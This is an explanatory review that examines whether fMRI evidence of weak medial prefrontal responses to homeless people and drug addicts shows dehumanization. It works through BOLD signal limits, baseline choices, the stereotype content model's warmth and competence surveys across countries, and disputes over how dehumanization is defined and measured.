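# Brain imaging of dehumanization and the stereotype content model

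## The claim and the brain measure behind it

In their 2006 paper *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske, psychologists then at Princeton University, reported that photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not significantly activate the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), a region at the front of the brain that usually responds when people think about other people. Photographs of other groups, including elderly people, business professionals and Olympic athletes, did activate it. Harris and Fiske concluded that people may see the most despised groups as less than human.

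They had predicted the result from the stereotype content model, a theory that sorts social groups by how well-meaning and how able people think they are. People tend to rate homeless people and addicts low on both. Psychologists had argued for decades that severe prejudice involves seeing its targets as less than fully human, but they had relied largely on self-reports, and people may not admit to a prejudice they know is shameful. Brain scans seemed to offer evidence that did not depend on candor. Researchers still use the finding as such evidence. A 2026 review, *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, lists weak mPFC responses to homeless people and drug addicts among the signs of dehumanization. Other researchers have since scanned people looking at robots or playing against computers to learn whether people perceive minds in machines. How much any of these scans can show depends on what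 the scanner measures and what mPFC activity means.

### What the scanner records

Harris and Fiske used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the firing of neurons only indirectly, through a side effect in the blood. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism. When neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen, and local blood flow rises within about two seconds to supply it. Blood flow grows by 30 to 50 percent while oxygen use grows by only 10 to 15 percent, so fresh blood flushes out deoxygenated hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein after it has released its oxygen. Deoxygenated hemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field and darkens the image, so that patch of the image brightens when there is less of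 it.

This brightening is the fMRI signal, also called the BOLD ("blood-oxygen-level-dependent") signal. It is small, typically 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the image's intensity. It is also slow, peaking four to six seconds after the neural activity and taking 12 to 20 seconds to die away.

Researchers disagree about how closely the fMRI signal follows the brain's use of energy. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside the signal in 40 volunteers. In about 40 percent of the voxels that responded (the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain), oxygen use moved in the opposite direction to the signal. During mental arithmetic, this mismatch occurred in 31 percent of the voxels where the signal rose and 66 percent of those where it fell. A reanalysis of the same data, *Opposing BOLD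 signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of the mismatch to noise in the oxygen estimates, since 77.2 percent of voxels showed no significant change in oxygen use across the group. One of its reviewers replied that the analysis could not tell whether oxygen use in those voxels was really unchanged or there was too little data to detect a change. Both analyses are consistent with the usual interpretation of a rise in signal, at least on average. A fall below baseline is harder to interpret, and such falls are common in a set of regions that includes the mPFC.

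### Why every result is a comparison

*Functional Imaging of Autonomic Regulation* explains that the fMRI signal shows only how activity changes from one moment to another, not its absolute level. Experimenters therefore scan people in at least two conditions and subtract the signal in one from the signal in the other. If the conditions differ in a single mental process, the difference in signal should reflect that process.

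The condition they subtract is the baseline. It can be another task, but it is often a rest period in which the participant stares at a cross in the middle of the screen, as in Harris and Fiske's study.

The subtraction happens inside a statistical model, which a computer fits to each voxel separately:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the signal measured in that voxel over the whole scan. X holds the expected response over time, calculated from when each kind of picture appeared and the known delay of the blood response. The β values are the sizes of response that best fit the data, one for each kind of picture, and ε is the noise left over. When the cross periods are the baseline, the β for photographs of elderly people is the rise in signal above its level during the cross. To compare elderly people with drug addicts, researchers subtract one β from the other, then divide the result by its uncertainty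 to get a t value. They call the difference significant if t passes a threshold. A region with "no significant activation" is one where t is below that threshold. Its response may be zero, or positive but too small or too variable to pass.

The choice of baseline can change how a result looks even when the brain's response to the pictures stays the same. In an invented example, the signal in an mPFC voxel is 1,000 while participants look at the cross, 1,006 while they judge people and 1,000 while they judge objects. Relative to the cross, judging people activates the voxel by 0.6 percent and judging objects has no effect. If participants got bored and started thinking about their friends while looking at the cross, the signal during the cross might also rise to 1,006. Judging people would then appear to have no effect and judging objects would appear to deactivate the voxel, although the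 difference between people and objects would be unchanged.

This concern applies to the mPFC. *Why should cognitive neuroscientists study the brain's resting state?* lists it among the regions that are more active at rest than during demanding tasks. Experimenters also cannot control what participants think about during rest. Specialists who map language areas before brain surgery have had the same difficulty. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* shows that the map for one language task changes when the comparison condition changes from rest to a judgment about tones.

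### Why researchers linked the mPFC to thinking about people

The two frontal lobes lie behind the forehead, with a narrow gap between them. The mPFC is the surface of each lobe that faces this gap. It is a large region, and researchers distinguish an upper (dorsal) part from a lower (ventral) one.

The mPFC's reputation as a social region came from experiments that compared people with objects. Mitchell, Heatherton and Macrae (2002), in *Distinct Neural Systems Subserve Person and Object Knowledge*, scanned participants while they made judgments about people or objects. The mPFC was one of several regions that were more active for people. However, judgments about people changed activity in these regions only slightly from baseline. Most of the difference arose because judgments about objects lowered activity significantly below baseline, which is the same pattern as in the invented example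 of the bored participants.

People differ from objects in many ways besides having minds, such as being alive and moving about. Mason, Banfield and Macrae (2004), in *Thinking about actions*, narrowed the comparison by asking identical questions about the actions of people and of dogs. Judgments about people engaged parts of the prefrontal cortex, including the right medial frontal gyrus, while judgments about dogs engaged regions further back in the brain. Because dogs are also alive and move about, those traits cannot easily explain the difference.

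Another possibility was that the mPFC responds to forming an opinion, whatever the opinion is about. Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2005), in *Forming impressions of people versus inanimate objects*, tested this with 14 participants. On each trial, participants saw a photograph of a man's face, a computer or a car with a sentence about it, such as that the man had promised not to smoke in his apartment or that coffee had been spilled on the computer. A cue told them either to form an impression of the person or object, or to remember the order of the sentences. The upper mPFC was more active when participants formed impressions of people than in any of the other three conditions, and only impressions of people raised its activity reliably above the resting baseline. The same pattern appeared in the voxels that the researchers had identified in an earlier experiment, so it did not depend on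 choosing a region after seeing the results.

The authors took this to mean that the region specifically tracks the understanding of another person's psychology, but their statistics are less clear. Activity was higher for people than for objects, and higher for forming impressions than for remembering order. However, the instruction to form an impression did not detectably raise activity more for people than for computers and cars. Activity may have been highest for impressions of people because two separate effects added together.

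The location of the activity also matters. Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji found activity in an arc along the upper part of the mPFC. The peaks that Harris and Fiske reported a year later for elderly people, athletes and the other groups were roughly two centimeters below the lowest peak of that arc, though both sets of results are labeled mPFC.

A separate line of work looked more directly at how people think about minds. Mentalizing, or theory of mind, means inferring or attributing mental states such as beliefs, wishes and feelings, usually to explain or predict what someone will do. In a typical test, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the participant has to work out where the character will look. To answer correctly, the participant must keep track of a belief they know is false. In another test, the participant sees only the area around a stranger's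 eyes and has to guess what the stranger is thinking or feeling. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, the two areas most commonly involved in mentalizing across such tasks are the mPFC and the temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain above the ear.

By 2006, other laboratories had also reported mPFC activity when people thought about themselves, weighed personal moral dilemmas, and tried to second-guess another player in a trust game. Harris and Fiske concluded from this range of tasks that the mPFC "activates whenever people are thinking about a person, whether self or other." They added in a footnote that they were not claiming social thinking is the region's only function, and that its exact functions were still under investigation. They relied on the finding that the mPFC is regularly more active when people think about people than when they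 think about objects.

### From a weak signal to dehumanization

Most of these experiments told participants what to think about. Guessing the feelings behind a pair of eyes, for example, requires mentalizing. The 2006 experiment did not require it, because participants only had to choose which of four emotions each photograph made them feel.

Any thought about that person's mind would therefore have been spontaneous. Spontaneous mind perception means treating something as having a mind without being asked to think about its mind. People readily do this even with things that have no mind. In their 2011 paper *Dehumanized Perception*, Harris and Fiske mention people who talk to their cars and computers, and experiments in which viewers read intentions into simple moving shapes. They argue that this makes it all the more striking when a human being does not prompt the same response. They call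 this failure dehumanized perception, which means looking at another person without spontaneously considering that person's thoughts and feelings.

The prediction in 2006 was that if people dehumanize a group, the group should produce little activity in the mPFC. Anyone who cites the result as evidence of dehumanization has to reason in the opposite direction, from the scan to the perceiver's attitude, and that takes four steps.

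1. Activity in the mPFC indicates that a perceiver is considering a mind. The evidence that bears on this is a survey of everything that raises activity in the region, including tasks in which nobody's mind is at issue.

2. Low-low groups, which people stereotype as neither warm (well-meaning) nor competent (able to carry out their intentions), evoke little of this activity. Testing this takes direct comparisons between these groups and others, in samples large enough to detect a modest difference, and repetitions with new participants and new photographs.

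3. Perceivers therefore do not spontaneously consider the minds of people in these groups. This calls for a measure of thought that works without a scanner, and in 2011 Harris and Fiske, who acknowledged that their brain data did not actually show it, counted the verbs for mental states that participants used when describing a day in a homeless person's life.

4. Failing to consider someone's mind in this way is dehumanization. Part of this is a question of definition, and the rest turns on whether people who show the failure also regard the person as less human, or treat that person worse, than they would a stranger to whom they had simply paid no attention.

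## The stereotype content model

Harris and Fiske took their prediction from a model that Fiske had published in 2002 with Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* argued that prejudice is often more mixed than simple dislike, which is how social psychologists had mostly treated it. According to the paper, people may like a group without respecting it, or respect a group without liking it, and only a few groups are neither liked nor respected.

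### Warmth, competence and four emotions

People who meet a stranger want to know what the stranger intends and whether he or she can carry it out. Fiske and colleagues proposed that people judge groups in the same way, by their warmth and competence.

According to the model, people infer a group's warmth and competence from its position in society. They assume that groups with high status, meaning good jobs and money, are competent, and that groups competing with their own for jobs, power or public money are cold. Even an unsuccessful group can compete in this sense. For example, people who see welfare recipients as a drain on taxes think the recipients' interests conflict with their own.

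The emotion a group evokes depends on how people explain its success or failure. They pity groups that seem badly off through no fault of their own, and feel contempt or disgust for groups that seem to have caused their own problems. Success evokes pride when it reflects well on the perceiver, and envy when it seems to come at the perceiver's expense.

| Stereotype | Perceived position | Emotion | Examples in the American surveys |
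|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | High status, not competing | Pride, admiration | Middle-class people, Christians, students |
| Warm but not competent | Low status, not competing | Pity | Elderly people, disabled people |
| Competent but not warm | High status, competing | Envy | Rich people, professionals, Asians, Jews |
| Neither warm nor competent | Low status, competing | Contempt, disgust | Homeless people, welfare recipients, poor people |

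### How researchers place groups on the map

Fiske and colleagues began by asking 31 people in Massachusetts to list the types of people that society divides into groups. They made a list of 23 groups from these answers and some additions of their own. Then 73 students and 38 other adults rated the groups on five-point scales, using adjectives such as "confident" and "intelligent" for competence, and "sincere" and "good-natured" for warmth. Participants also rated how prestigious each group's jobs were, and whether resources that went to the group would be lost to "people like me."

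Participants were asked how American society views each group, not what they themselves believed. This made it easier to report an unflattering stereotype. The ratings therefore describe a shared stereotype, whereas a brain scan records one person's response. Someone can know that society looks down on homeless people without personally looking down on them.

The average ratings gave each group a position on a chart of warmth against competence. The researchers used cluster analysis to find out which groups belonged together. This procedure starts with each group as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. A sudden jump in the distance between merged clusters means the procedure has begun to combine unlike groups, so the researchers stopped just before the jump. A second procedure then assigned each group to one of the resulting clusters.

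None of the clusters in this survey was high on both dimensions, so the researchers surveyed 148 students using a list that included groups the students belonged to. Groups then appeared in all four quadrants. The middle class, Christians, students, women and White people averaged 3.78 for competence and 3.79 for warmth. The cluster that contained rich people and professionals averaged 4.29 and 3.23, and the cluster of elderly people, disabled people and people with intellectual disabilities averaged 2.28 and 3.73. Homeless people, poor people and welfare recipients formed the cluster that was low on both dimensions, averaging 1.97 for competence and 2.42 for warmth.

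"High" and "low" are relative here. The "cold" cluster of rich people and professionals scored above 3, the midpoint of the warmth scale. Seven of the 24 groups, including Muslims, gay men and blue-collar workers, landed in the middle of the chart and fit none of the quadrants. Some of these may combine opposite stereotypes. Black people landed in the middle as a single group, but when the earlier survey listed Black professionals and poor Black people separately, the professionals fell in the competent but cold cluster and poor Black people fell in the cluster low on both warmth and competence.

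The list did not include drug addicts, one of the two low-low groups that Harris and Fiske later used. It included drug dealers, but the researchers left them out of the clusters because their warmth score of 1.45 was so far below all the others.

The surveys strongly supported the predicted link between status and competence. Across groups, the correlation was .97 or .98 in every study, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Competition and warmth correlated at −.53 to −.69, so groups that seemed more competitive tended to seem less warm. These figures compare group averages, which smooth out disagreements between people. Within individual participants' ratings, the correlations were weaker, averaging .64 to .88 for status and competence and −.11 to −.36 for competition and warmth.

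A correlation of .98 between status and competence could mean that the researchers had measured the same thing twice. They replied that the result was not inevitable, since resentful participants could have described high-status groups as lucky and stupid. They also removed education from the status scale in the second survey, because it overlaps with intelligence, and the correlation stayed at .98. Neither reply shows whether people infer competence from status or think that competent groups gain status.

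The evidence on emotions fit the model less closely. Fifty-five students, 50 of them women, rated how strongly each group evoked 24 emotions. Envy was highest for the competent but cold groups, as predicted, and contempt was highest for the groups low in both warmth and competence. But these last groups evoked more pity (3.39) than contempt (2.50), and almost as much pity as elderly and disabled people did (3.66). The contempt score was an average of eight emotions, including anger, shame and disgust, so it does not show how much disgust these groups evoked.

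By 2006 Harris and Fiske were describing the low-low emotion as disgust. Emotion Researcher's *The Negative Side of Disgust* likewise reports that people feel disgust and, somewhat less strongly, contempt toward homeless people and drug addicts. In their experiment, Harris and Fiske used only photographs that students had rated as evoking the predicted emotion more than the other three, so a picture of a homeless person that mainly evoked pity would have been excluded. The experiment therefore tested responses to pictures of low-low groups that mainly evoked disgust, which may differ from responses to the groups in general.

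### From emotions to behavior

In 2007 Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended the model to predict how people treat each kind of group, and called the extension the BIAS map, for "Behaviors from Intergroup Affect and Stereotypes." *Self-Stigma Among People With Mental Health Problems* (Gärtner, Asbrock and colleagues, 2022) summarizes its predictions. Warmth determines active behavior, so people help or protect groups they see as warm and fight or attack groups they see as cold. Competence determines passive behavior, so people cooperate with groups they see as competent and exclude or ignore those they see as incompetent.

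The model therefore predicts that people will both help and neglect pitied groups, as when they donate to a charity for the disabled but do not hire disabled workers. It predicts that people will do business with envied groups in ordinary times but may also attack them, and that they will both attack and neglect groups seen as low in warmth and competence. Emotions predict these behaviors more strongly than stereotypes do, which suggests that stereotypes affect behavior largely through the emotions they evoke.

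Gärtner and colleagues applied the same idea to how people treat themselves, surveying 336 people with mental health problems. Those who saw themselves as less warm and less competent reported more contempt, anger, fear and shame toward themselves. These emotions statistically accounted for the link between self-image and self-harming behavior. Because all the answers came from a single survey, the study cannot show that the emotions caused the behavior.

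The BIAS map offers an explanation of cruelty other than dehumanization. It predicts that people will attack and neglect low-low groups out of contempt, whether or not they see members of those groups as less than human. Mistreatment of homeless people is therefore not, by itself, evidence of dehumanization.

### The same groups in other countries

Researchers have tested the model in many countries, including Germany, Norway, India, Romania and eight post-communist societies. In one of the larger tests, *Stereotypes of Social Groups in Mainland China*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 1,315 students in China to rate the warmth and competence of 41 groups, and another 268 to rate their status and competitiveness. The groups again formed four clusters. Status correlated with competence (.81) somewhat less strongly than in the United States, and competition correlated with warmth (−.77)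 somewhat more strongly. Some earlier Chinese studies had found no link between competition and warmth. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* reports that the link between status and competence also holds in Russia and other post-communist states, but is weaker there.

Although the four combinations recur across countries, the same group may fall into a different one in another country. Delplanque and Van Overwalle (2026) needed one group from each quadrant for their Belgian brain-imaging study, *The good, the bad, and the in-between*. They asked 30 people to rate 26 groups instead of relying on American results. Poor people scored 3.42 for warmth, significantly above the midpoint, and 2.15 for competence, making them the clearest Belgian example of a group seen as warm but incompetent. In the American survey, poor people had been in the cluster rated low on both.

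| Group | United States (Fiske and colleagues) | China (Ji and colleagues) | Belgium (Delplanque and Van Overwalle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor people | Low-low | Warm, not competent | Warm, not competent |
| Welfare recipients | Low-low | Warm, not competent | Low-low |
| Homeless people or beggars | Low-low | Low-low | Not reported |
| Drug addicts | Not rated | Low-low | Not reported |
| Soldiers | Not rated | Warm and competent | Warm and competent |
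| Rich people | Competent, not warm | Competent, not warm | Competent, not warm |

Some of the differences may come from wording. For welfare recipients, the Belgian questionnaire used "doppers," a derogatory Dutch word for people who supposedly exploit unemployment benefits. A neutral term might have produced a warmer rating. Ratings also depend on which other groups are listed. The Chinese list included terrorists and criminals, and poor people may seem kind by comparison.

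A group's placement can also differ between samples from the same country. In the first American survey, students placed disabled people with the warm but incompetent groups, while the other adults, many of them the students' friends and relatives, placed them in the low-low cluster. Harris and Fiske later used disabled people as one of their two examples of a pitied group. In China, government workers fell among the competent but cold groups in one study in 2011 and in the low-low quadrant in another in 2017. The low-low groups in Ji and colleagues' survey include urban management officers, who have jobs and official authority.

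A study of how the brain responds to low-low groups therefore needs ratings from people like those it scans. Homeless people and drug addicts are a safer choice than poor people, because the surveys in the table that included them, or beggars, rated them low-low. A study that took "poor people" from the American list and scanned Belgians would be testing the wrong emotion.

### Disputes over the two dimensions

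Fiske and colleagues treated warmth and competence as separate qualities because people who mean well are not necessarily capable. But in Ji and colleagues' survey, groups that seemed warmer also tended to seem more competent, with a correlation of .585. The stronger this correlation, the harder it is to distinguish the model from the older view that people like some groups and dislike others. On that view, groups rated low on both qualities would be the most disliked, and an unusual brain response to them might reflect the strength of the dislike.

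Comparisons can move ratings of warmth and competence in opposite directions. In one experiment, participants rated a working woman as warmer but less competent when her résumé showed that she had children.

Roland Imhoff and Alex Koch proposed that the relation between competence and warmth is a curve, with moderately competent groups seen as the warmest and groups at either extreme seen as colder. The American averages fit this at the upper end, where rich people and professionals seemed more competent than the middle class but less warm. They do not fit at the lower end, where elderly and disabled people scored about as low on competence as homeless and poor people but 1.3 points higher on warmth. Harris and Fiske's prediction depends on this difference in warmth between pitied and despised groups, which competence does not explain.

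Collins, Zhu and Rateau (2024), in *The neural representation of stereotype content*, asked instead whether people judge warmth and competence separately. They used people's tendency to judge a thing as more like the one they saw just before when the two are already fairly similar. Thirty-six participants rated a rapid series of groups, such as nurses and accountants, on warmth or competence while electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG).

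If people judge warmth separately from competence, a group's warmth rating should shift toward that of the previous group whenever the two are similarly warm, even if they differ in competence. To measure the shift, the researchers divided the gap between ratings of successive groups by the gap between ratings of groups that did not follow each other. A ratio below 1 means the ratings moved closer together. The ratio was 0.87 for groups similar in both warmth and competence, and 0.97 for groups that differed in both. For groups similar only in the quality being rated, it was 0.94, which was not reliably different from 0.97. Similarly, in the EEG recordings, groups that differed in one quality produced brain responses as distinct as groups that differed in both, starting about 200 milliseconds after a group's name appeared.

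Collins and colleagues concluded that the two dimensions are not separable, either psychologically or in the brain. The effects were small, and the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.94 runs from 0.86 to 1.01, so warmth and competence may still be partly separate. Even if people take in both at once, they can place groups in all four quadrants, just as someone can take in a rectangle at a glance and still distinguish tall ones from wide ones. The finding therefore does not undermine Harris and Fiske's choice of groups, but it makes researchers less likely to find separate brain responses for warmth and competence.

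Researchers also dispute whether warmth is really two qualities, sociability and morality. A con artist, for example, can be friendly without being honest. Fiske and colleagues acknowledged that their warmth scale mixed the two, but pointed out that all its adjectives describe good intentions toward others. In their second survey, ratings of "friendly" and "trustworthy" correlated closely enough to form a single scale. Ji and colleagues also found that two dimensions were enough, although an earlier Chinese study had found that morality was needed as a third. The distinction could matter for low-low groups, because Harris and Fiske attribute the disgust these groups evoke to perceived moral failings, but a low warmth score does not show whether people find a group immoral or merely unfriendly.

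Comparing groups also requires the scales to work the same way for all of them. "Independent" might suggest ability in a professional but isolation in a homeless person. Fiske and colleagues partly addressed this by analyzing the ratings of each group separately and keeping only adjectives that went together across groups. That shows the adjectives belong on the same scale, but not that a score of 3 means the same thing for every group. They had also dropped negative adjectives after a preliminary study because participants did not use them consistently. A low warmth score therefore means people do not think of a group as kind or sincere, but not necessarily that they think of it as malicious.

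Finally, participants rated groups on warmth and competence because the researchers asked them to. In 2016 Koch and colleagues asked people to arrange the names of groups on a screen by similarity, without telling them what to compare. The arrangements mainly reflected how powerful and well-off the groups were and how progressive or conservative their beliefs seemed. Warmth was not one of the main dimensions, although groups near the middle of both dimensions tended to seem the warmest. Fiske and colleagues had not claimed that their dimensions were the only ones, and people may sort groups by one set of qualities but decide how to treat them by another. Still, the result leaves open whether people viewing photographs in a scanner think about warmth at all.

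### The step from disgust to dehumanization

According to the model, people see low-low groups as cold and incompetent and feel disgust toward them. This does not imply that people see them as less than human. In the opening of the 2002 paper, Fiske and colleagues describe rich people as the group that others dislike as "cold and inhuman." Yet in the abstract of their 2006 paper, Harris and Fiske present the dehumanization of low-low groups as a prediction of the model.

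They reach this conclusion by adding a premise about disgust. They argue that pride, envy and pity always involve another person, present or implied, but that people can feel disgust toward objects. Disgust can therefore make a person "functionally equivalent" to an object.

Harris and Fiske had students rate pictures of objects as well as people. A space shuttle evoked pride, a collapsed building evoked pity and a stack of money evoked envy. It is easy to think of people connected with each of these objects, such as the engineers who built the shuttle or the victims in the building. Participants said they envied the owner of the money, not the money itself. By contrast, disgust at vomit or an overflowing toilet does not depend on thinking about anyone.

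Other examples fit less neatly. People pity injured dogs, so pity seems to require a creature that can suffer, but not necessarily a human. Like disgust, many other emotions don't require a person as their target. People fear storms and get angry at printers, for example. Disgust is unusual in this respect only when compared with pride, envy and pity. The 2002 paper also lists anger, contempt and resentment alongside disgust as responses to low-low groups, and it is hard to resent someone without thinking they have done something wrong.

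A larger problem is that an emotion can work differently toward people than toward objects. Someone afraid of a mugger wonders what he wants, which nobody wonders about a storm they fear. Similarly, disgust at a person who cheats a dying relative depends on what the cheat knew and intended. So the fact that people feel disgust toward mindless things does not show that they ignore the mind of a person who disgusts them. Harris and Fiske need the stronger claim that disgust toward low-low groups is more like disgust at vomit than disgust at a cheat.

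The model gives some reason to doubt this. Low warmth means that a group seems to have bad intentions, and Harris and Fiske trace disgust toward low-low groups to moral violations and to problems that these groups supposedly brought on themselves. Someone who blames people for their choices is treating them as having minds. One could reply that a questionnaire makes people think about a group's intentions, while a brief look at a photograph may evoke disgust without such thoughts. The model is consistent with that reply but does not predict it.

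Other arguments give some support for linking disgust to dehumanization. *Filthy Animals* (Landry, Ihm and Schooler, 2021) describes disgust as part of an evolved system that keeps people away from sources of disease. Disgust toward a group can reduce empathy and encourage people to dehumanize its members. On this account, disgust makes people less interested in someone's feelings, which is closer to what Harris and Fiske's argument requires than the fact that objects can be disgusting.

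Emotions other than disgust also have this effect. Giner-Sorolla and Russell, in *Not Just Disgust* (2019), asked 115 British students how strongly they felt anger, disgust, fear and contempt toward nine groups, and how well words such as "beast" and "creature" described each group. Disgust was the strongest predictor of the animal words, but anger and fear also predicted them independently. The students felt more anger than disgust toward terrorists, yet rated them as more animal-like than any other group except pedophiles. Contempt, Fiske and colleagues' original name for the low-low emotion, did not predict the animal words.

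Anger and disgust correlated at .80 in that study, so their effects are hard to separate. In a later experiment, Giner-Sorolla and Russell therefore described an invented group as either harmful or abnormal. Both descriptions increased dehumanization compared with a neutral one. The increase was associated with anger for the harmful group and with disgust for the abnormal group. If anger, like disgust, can accompany dehumanization, people can dehumanize groups outside the low-low quadrant. Whether calling a group "beasts" is the same as failing to think about its members' minds depends on the definition of dehumanization.

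## What it means to dehumanize someone

Psychologists use "dehumanization" to mean several different things. Harris and Fiske count a person as dehumanized when others fail to think about that person's mind. Giner-Sorolla and Russell counted a group as dehumanized when students agreed that words such as "beast" described it. People can do either without the other. A shopper may ignore a cashier's thoughts without considering her a beast, and a soldier may call the enemy beasts while worrying about what they are planning.

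### How psychologists define and measure it

Dehumanized perception is an absence of thought, but *Perceiving Humanity or Not* (Harris and Fiske, 2011) adds that it involves seeing the person as less than fully human. This is a belief about the person, which someone who wasn't thinking doesn't have to hold. The paper also reports that participants described dehumanized people as ill-intentioned, inept and strange. Calling someone ill-intentioned attributes an intention to them, so these participants could evidently think about the person's mind when asked in a questionnaire.

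Infrahumanization, a term that Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues introduced in 2000, means granting other groups fewer of the emotions that people consider uniquely human. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) summarizes the research. People think that animals share "primary" emotions such as fear and excitement, but that only humans feel "secondary" ones such as embarrassment and elation. They tend to attribute more secondary emotions, both pleasant and unpleasant, to their own group than to others, even when the groups are at peace, as French-speaking and Flemish-speaking Belgians are. After Hurricane Katrina, Black and Latino participants attributed fewer unpleasant secondary emotions to White victims than to Black and Latino victims, though White participants showed no such bias. How much participants attributed these emotions to victims predicted how willing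 they were to help.

Nick Haslam extended the idea from emotions to character traits. He distinguished traits that separate humans from animals, such as civility, rationality and maturity, from traits central to human nature, such as warmth, emotional responsiveness and depth. Denying people the uniquely human traits makes them seem like animals, which he called animalistic dehumanization, while denying them the traits of human nature makes them seem like machines, which he called mechanistic dehumanization. In one study, Italians dehumanized Haitians animalistically and Japanese people mechanistically. The more they dehumanized either group in that way, the less willing they were to help it after an earthquake.

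These measures are subtle because participants rate emotions or traits without knowing that the researchers will treat the answers as judgments of humanity. Kteily and colleagues measured blatant, or open, dehumanization with the "Ascent of Man," a picture of five silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human. Participants read in the instructions that "some people seem highly evolved whereas others seem no different than lower animals." They then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how evolved they considered the average member of each group.

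Some participants used the lower part of the scale, as the researchers had expected. On average, 172 Americans rated Arabs 10.6 points below Americans, and Muslims 14.0 points below Americans. They rated Europeans and Japanese people about the same as Americans. The wording of the instructions does not seem to have caused the differences, because 96 other participants who saw no instructions gave nearly identical ratings. The list covered national, ethnic and religious groups, so the results do not show where participants would have placed homeless people or drug addicts.

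Someone who dehumanizes a group on one measure may not do so on another. *Denying Humanity*, by Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues, gives a correlation of only about .20 between blatant and subtle measures. Noise may explain some of this weakness. It limits the expected correlation between two measures to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where a measure's reliability is its correlation with itself on another occasion. When 57 of Kteily and colleagues' participants repeated the ratings of Arabs after four months, the reliability was .60 for the Ascent scale and .46 for infrahumanization. These values give a rough ceiling of √(.60 × .46), or .53, which is still well above .20. The reliability of the uniquely human traits was −.02, so a low correlation with that measure is weak evidence on whether the two kinds of dehumanization are related. However, *A Process Account of Dehumanization*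 describes trait measures and image-based measures such as the Ascent scale as often highly correlated.

### Four states that the word can cover

Suppose a commuter walks past a homeless man in a station entrance in January and does not stop. Her behavior would look the same in at least four states of mind. One way to tell them apart is to imagine how she would answer if a friend asked whether the man is cold.

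She may have overlooked his mind because she was thinking about her train. In that case, she has no mistaken belief about him, and a reminder would be enough to make her think about him. If asked, she would say he must be freezing. She probably overlooked most of the other people in the entrance too. To show that she dehumanized him in particular, a researcher would have to find that she would have thought more about, say, a businessman sitting in the same place.

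She may instead deny the man a mind, believing that he has none and answering that he does not feel anything. *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Paladino and Haslam, 2021) calls such a belief "an ontological delusion" and says that no psychological account of dehumanization involves it. The paper defines dehumanization as seeing some people as lesser humans, not as literally nonhuman.

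She may instead be diminishing the man's mind, by thinking that he feels the cold but is not ashamed of begging, or that he cannot plan beyond his next drink. She already thinks he has some feelings, so reminding her of that would not change her view, and she would need to learn something about him.

Finally, she may disregard his mind, which means she knows that he is cold, ashamed and worried about the night ahead but does not care. Her understanding of his mental life may be entirely accurate, so neither a reminder nor more information would help.

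These states can occur together. A commuter may look away because she knows that if she thought about the man, she would feel obliged to help him. She then overlooks his mind because she has already recognized it. But none of the states requires the others, and people can diminish a mind without disregarding it. Over (2019) notes in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* that parents do not credit babies with complex thoughts, yet care for them devotedly. People also regard animals as less than human, but Britain's main animal welfare charity, the RSPCA, receives much more in donations than Shelter, the country's best-known charity for homeless people.

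| Notion | What researchers record | Closest state |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanized perception | Unprompted thought about a mind | Overlooking |
| Infrahumanization | Secondary emotions attributed to a group | Diminishing |
| Animalistic and mechanistic dehumanization | Human traits attributed to a group | Diminishing |
| Blatant dehumanization | Rating on the Ascent scale | Diminishing |

None of these methods measures whether participants care about the minds they recognize. The Ascent scale is also an imperfect measure of diminishing. Bruneau and colleagues think most people use it as a metaphor for superiority in morality, civilization or intelligence, without believing that Muslims, for example, are genetically closer to apes.

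Blatant dehumanization can also result from thinking about other people's minds and finding them alien, rather than from overlooking them. *Imagined otherness fuels blatant dehumanization of outgroups* (van Loon, Goldberg and Srivastava, 2024) examined how American Republicans and Democrats imagined that members of the other party understood the idea of America. In a survey of 771 people, those who thought the other party's understanding was further from that of a typical person dehumanized its members more. In an experiment with 398 people, changing how large this gap appeared to be affected dehumanization.

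### Whether the measures detect more than dislike

Over, a psychologist at the University of York, argues that much of the evidence for dehumanization shows instead that people think well of their own group and badly of others. She first objects to how Haslam chose his traits. He asked participants which traits distinguish humans from other species and which are part of human nature, and the answers were mostly flattering. If he had asked how humans differ from angels, Over suggests, people would have mentioned greed, jealousy, laziness and spite. Those are human traits too, and people readily attribute them to groups they dislike.

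Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. They first asked 30 people how strongly 60 traits applied to humans compared with other species, with robots and with angels. Participants associated both desirable traits, such as "generous," and undesirable ones, such as "corrupt" and "jealous," with humans. In seven further experiments on how people describe political opponents, immigrants and criminals, participants tended to attribute the desirable human traits more to their own group and the undesirable ones more to the other group. This is the pattern expected from dislike. If participants had seen these groups as less human, they should have attributed fewer human traits of both kinds to them.

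Vaes and colleagues reply that a word like "spiteful" is unsuitable for measuring dehumanization because it mainly expresses disapproval. A trait can apply only to humans without being an important part of what people mean by "human." They also point out that researchers had already tried to separate humanness from liking by using equal numbers of positive and negative items.

*Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (Over, 2020), a response to critics, argues that this balancing fails for emotions because it confuses how an emotion feels with how it reflects on a person. Guilt is unpleasant, but people who feel guilty about hurting others seem nicer than people who don't. For example, Kteily and colleagues used compassion, tenderness and hope as positive secondary emotions, and bitterness, regret and shame as negative ones. Regret and shame can both lead someone to apologize, so only bitterness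 is clearly unattractive. A participant who simply thought Arabs were less nice than Americans could therefore have appeared to infrahumanize Arabs.

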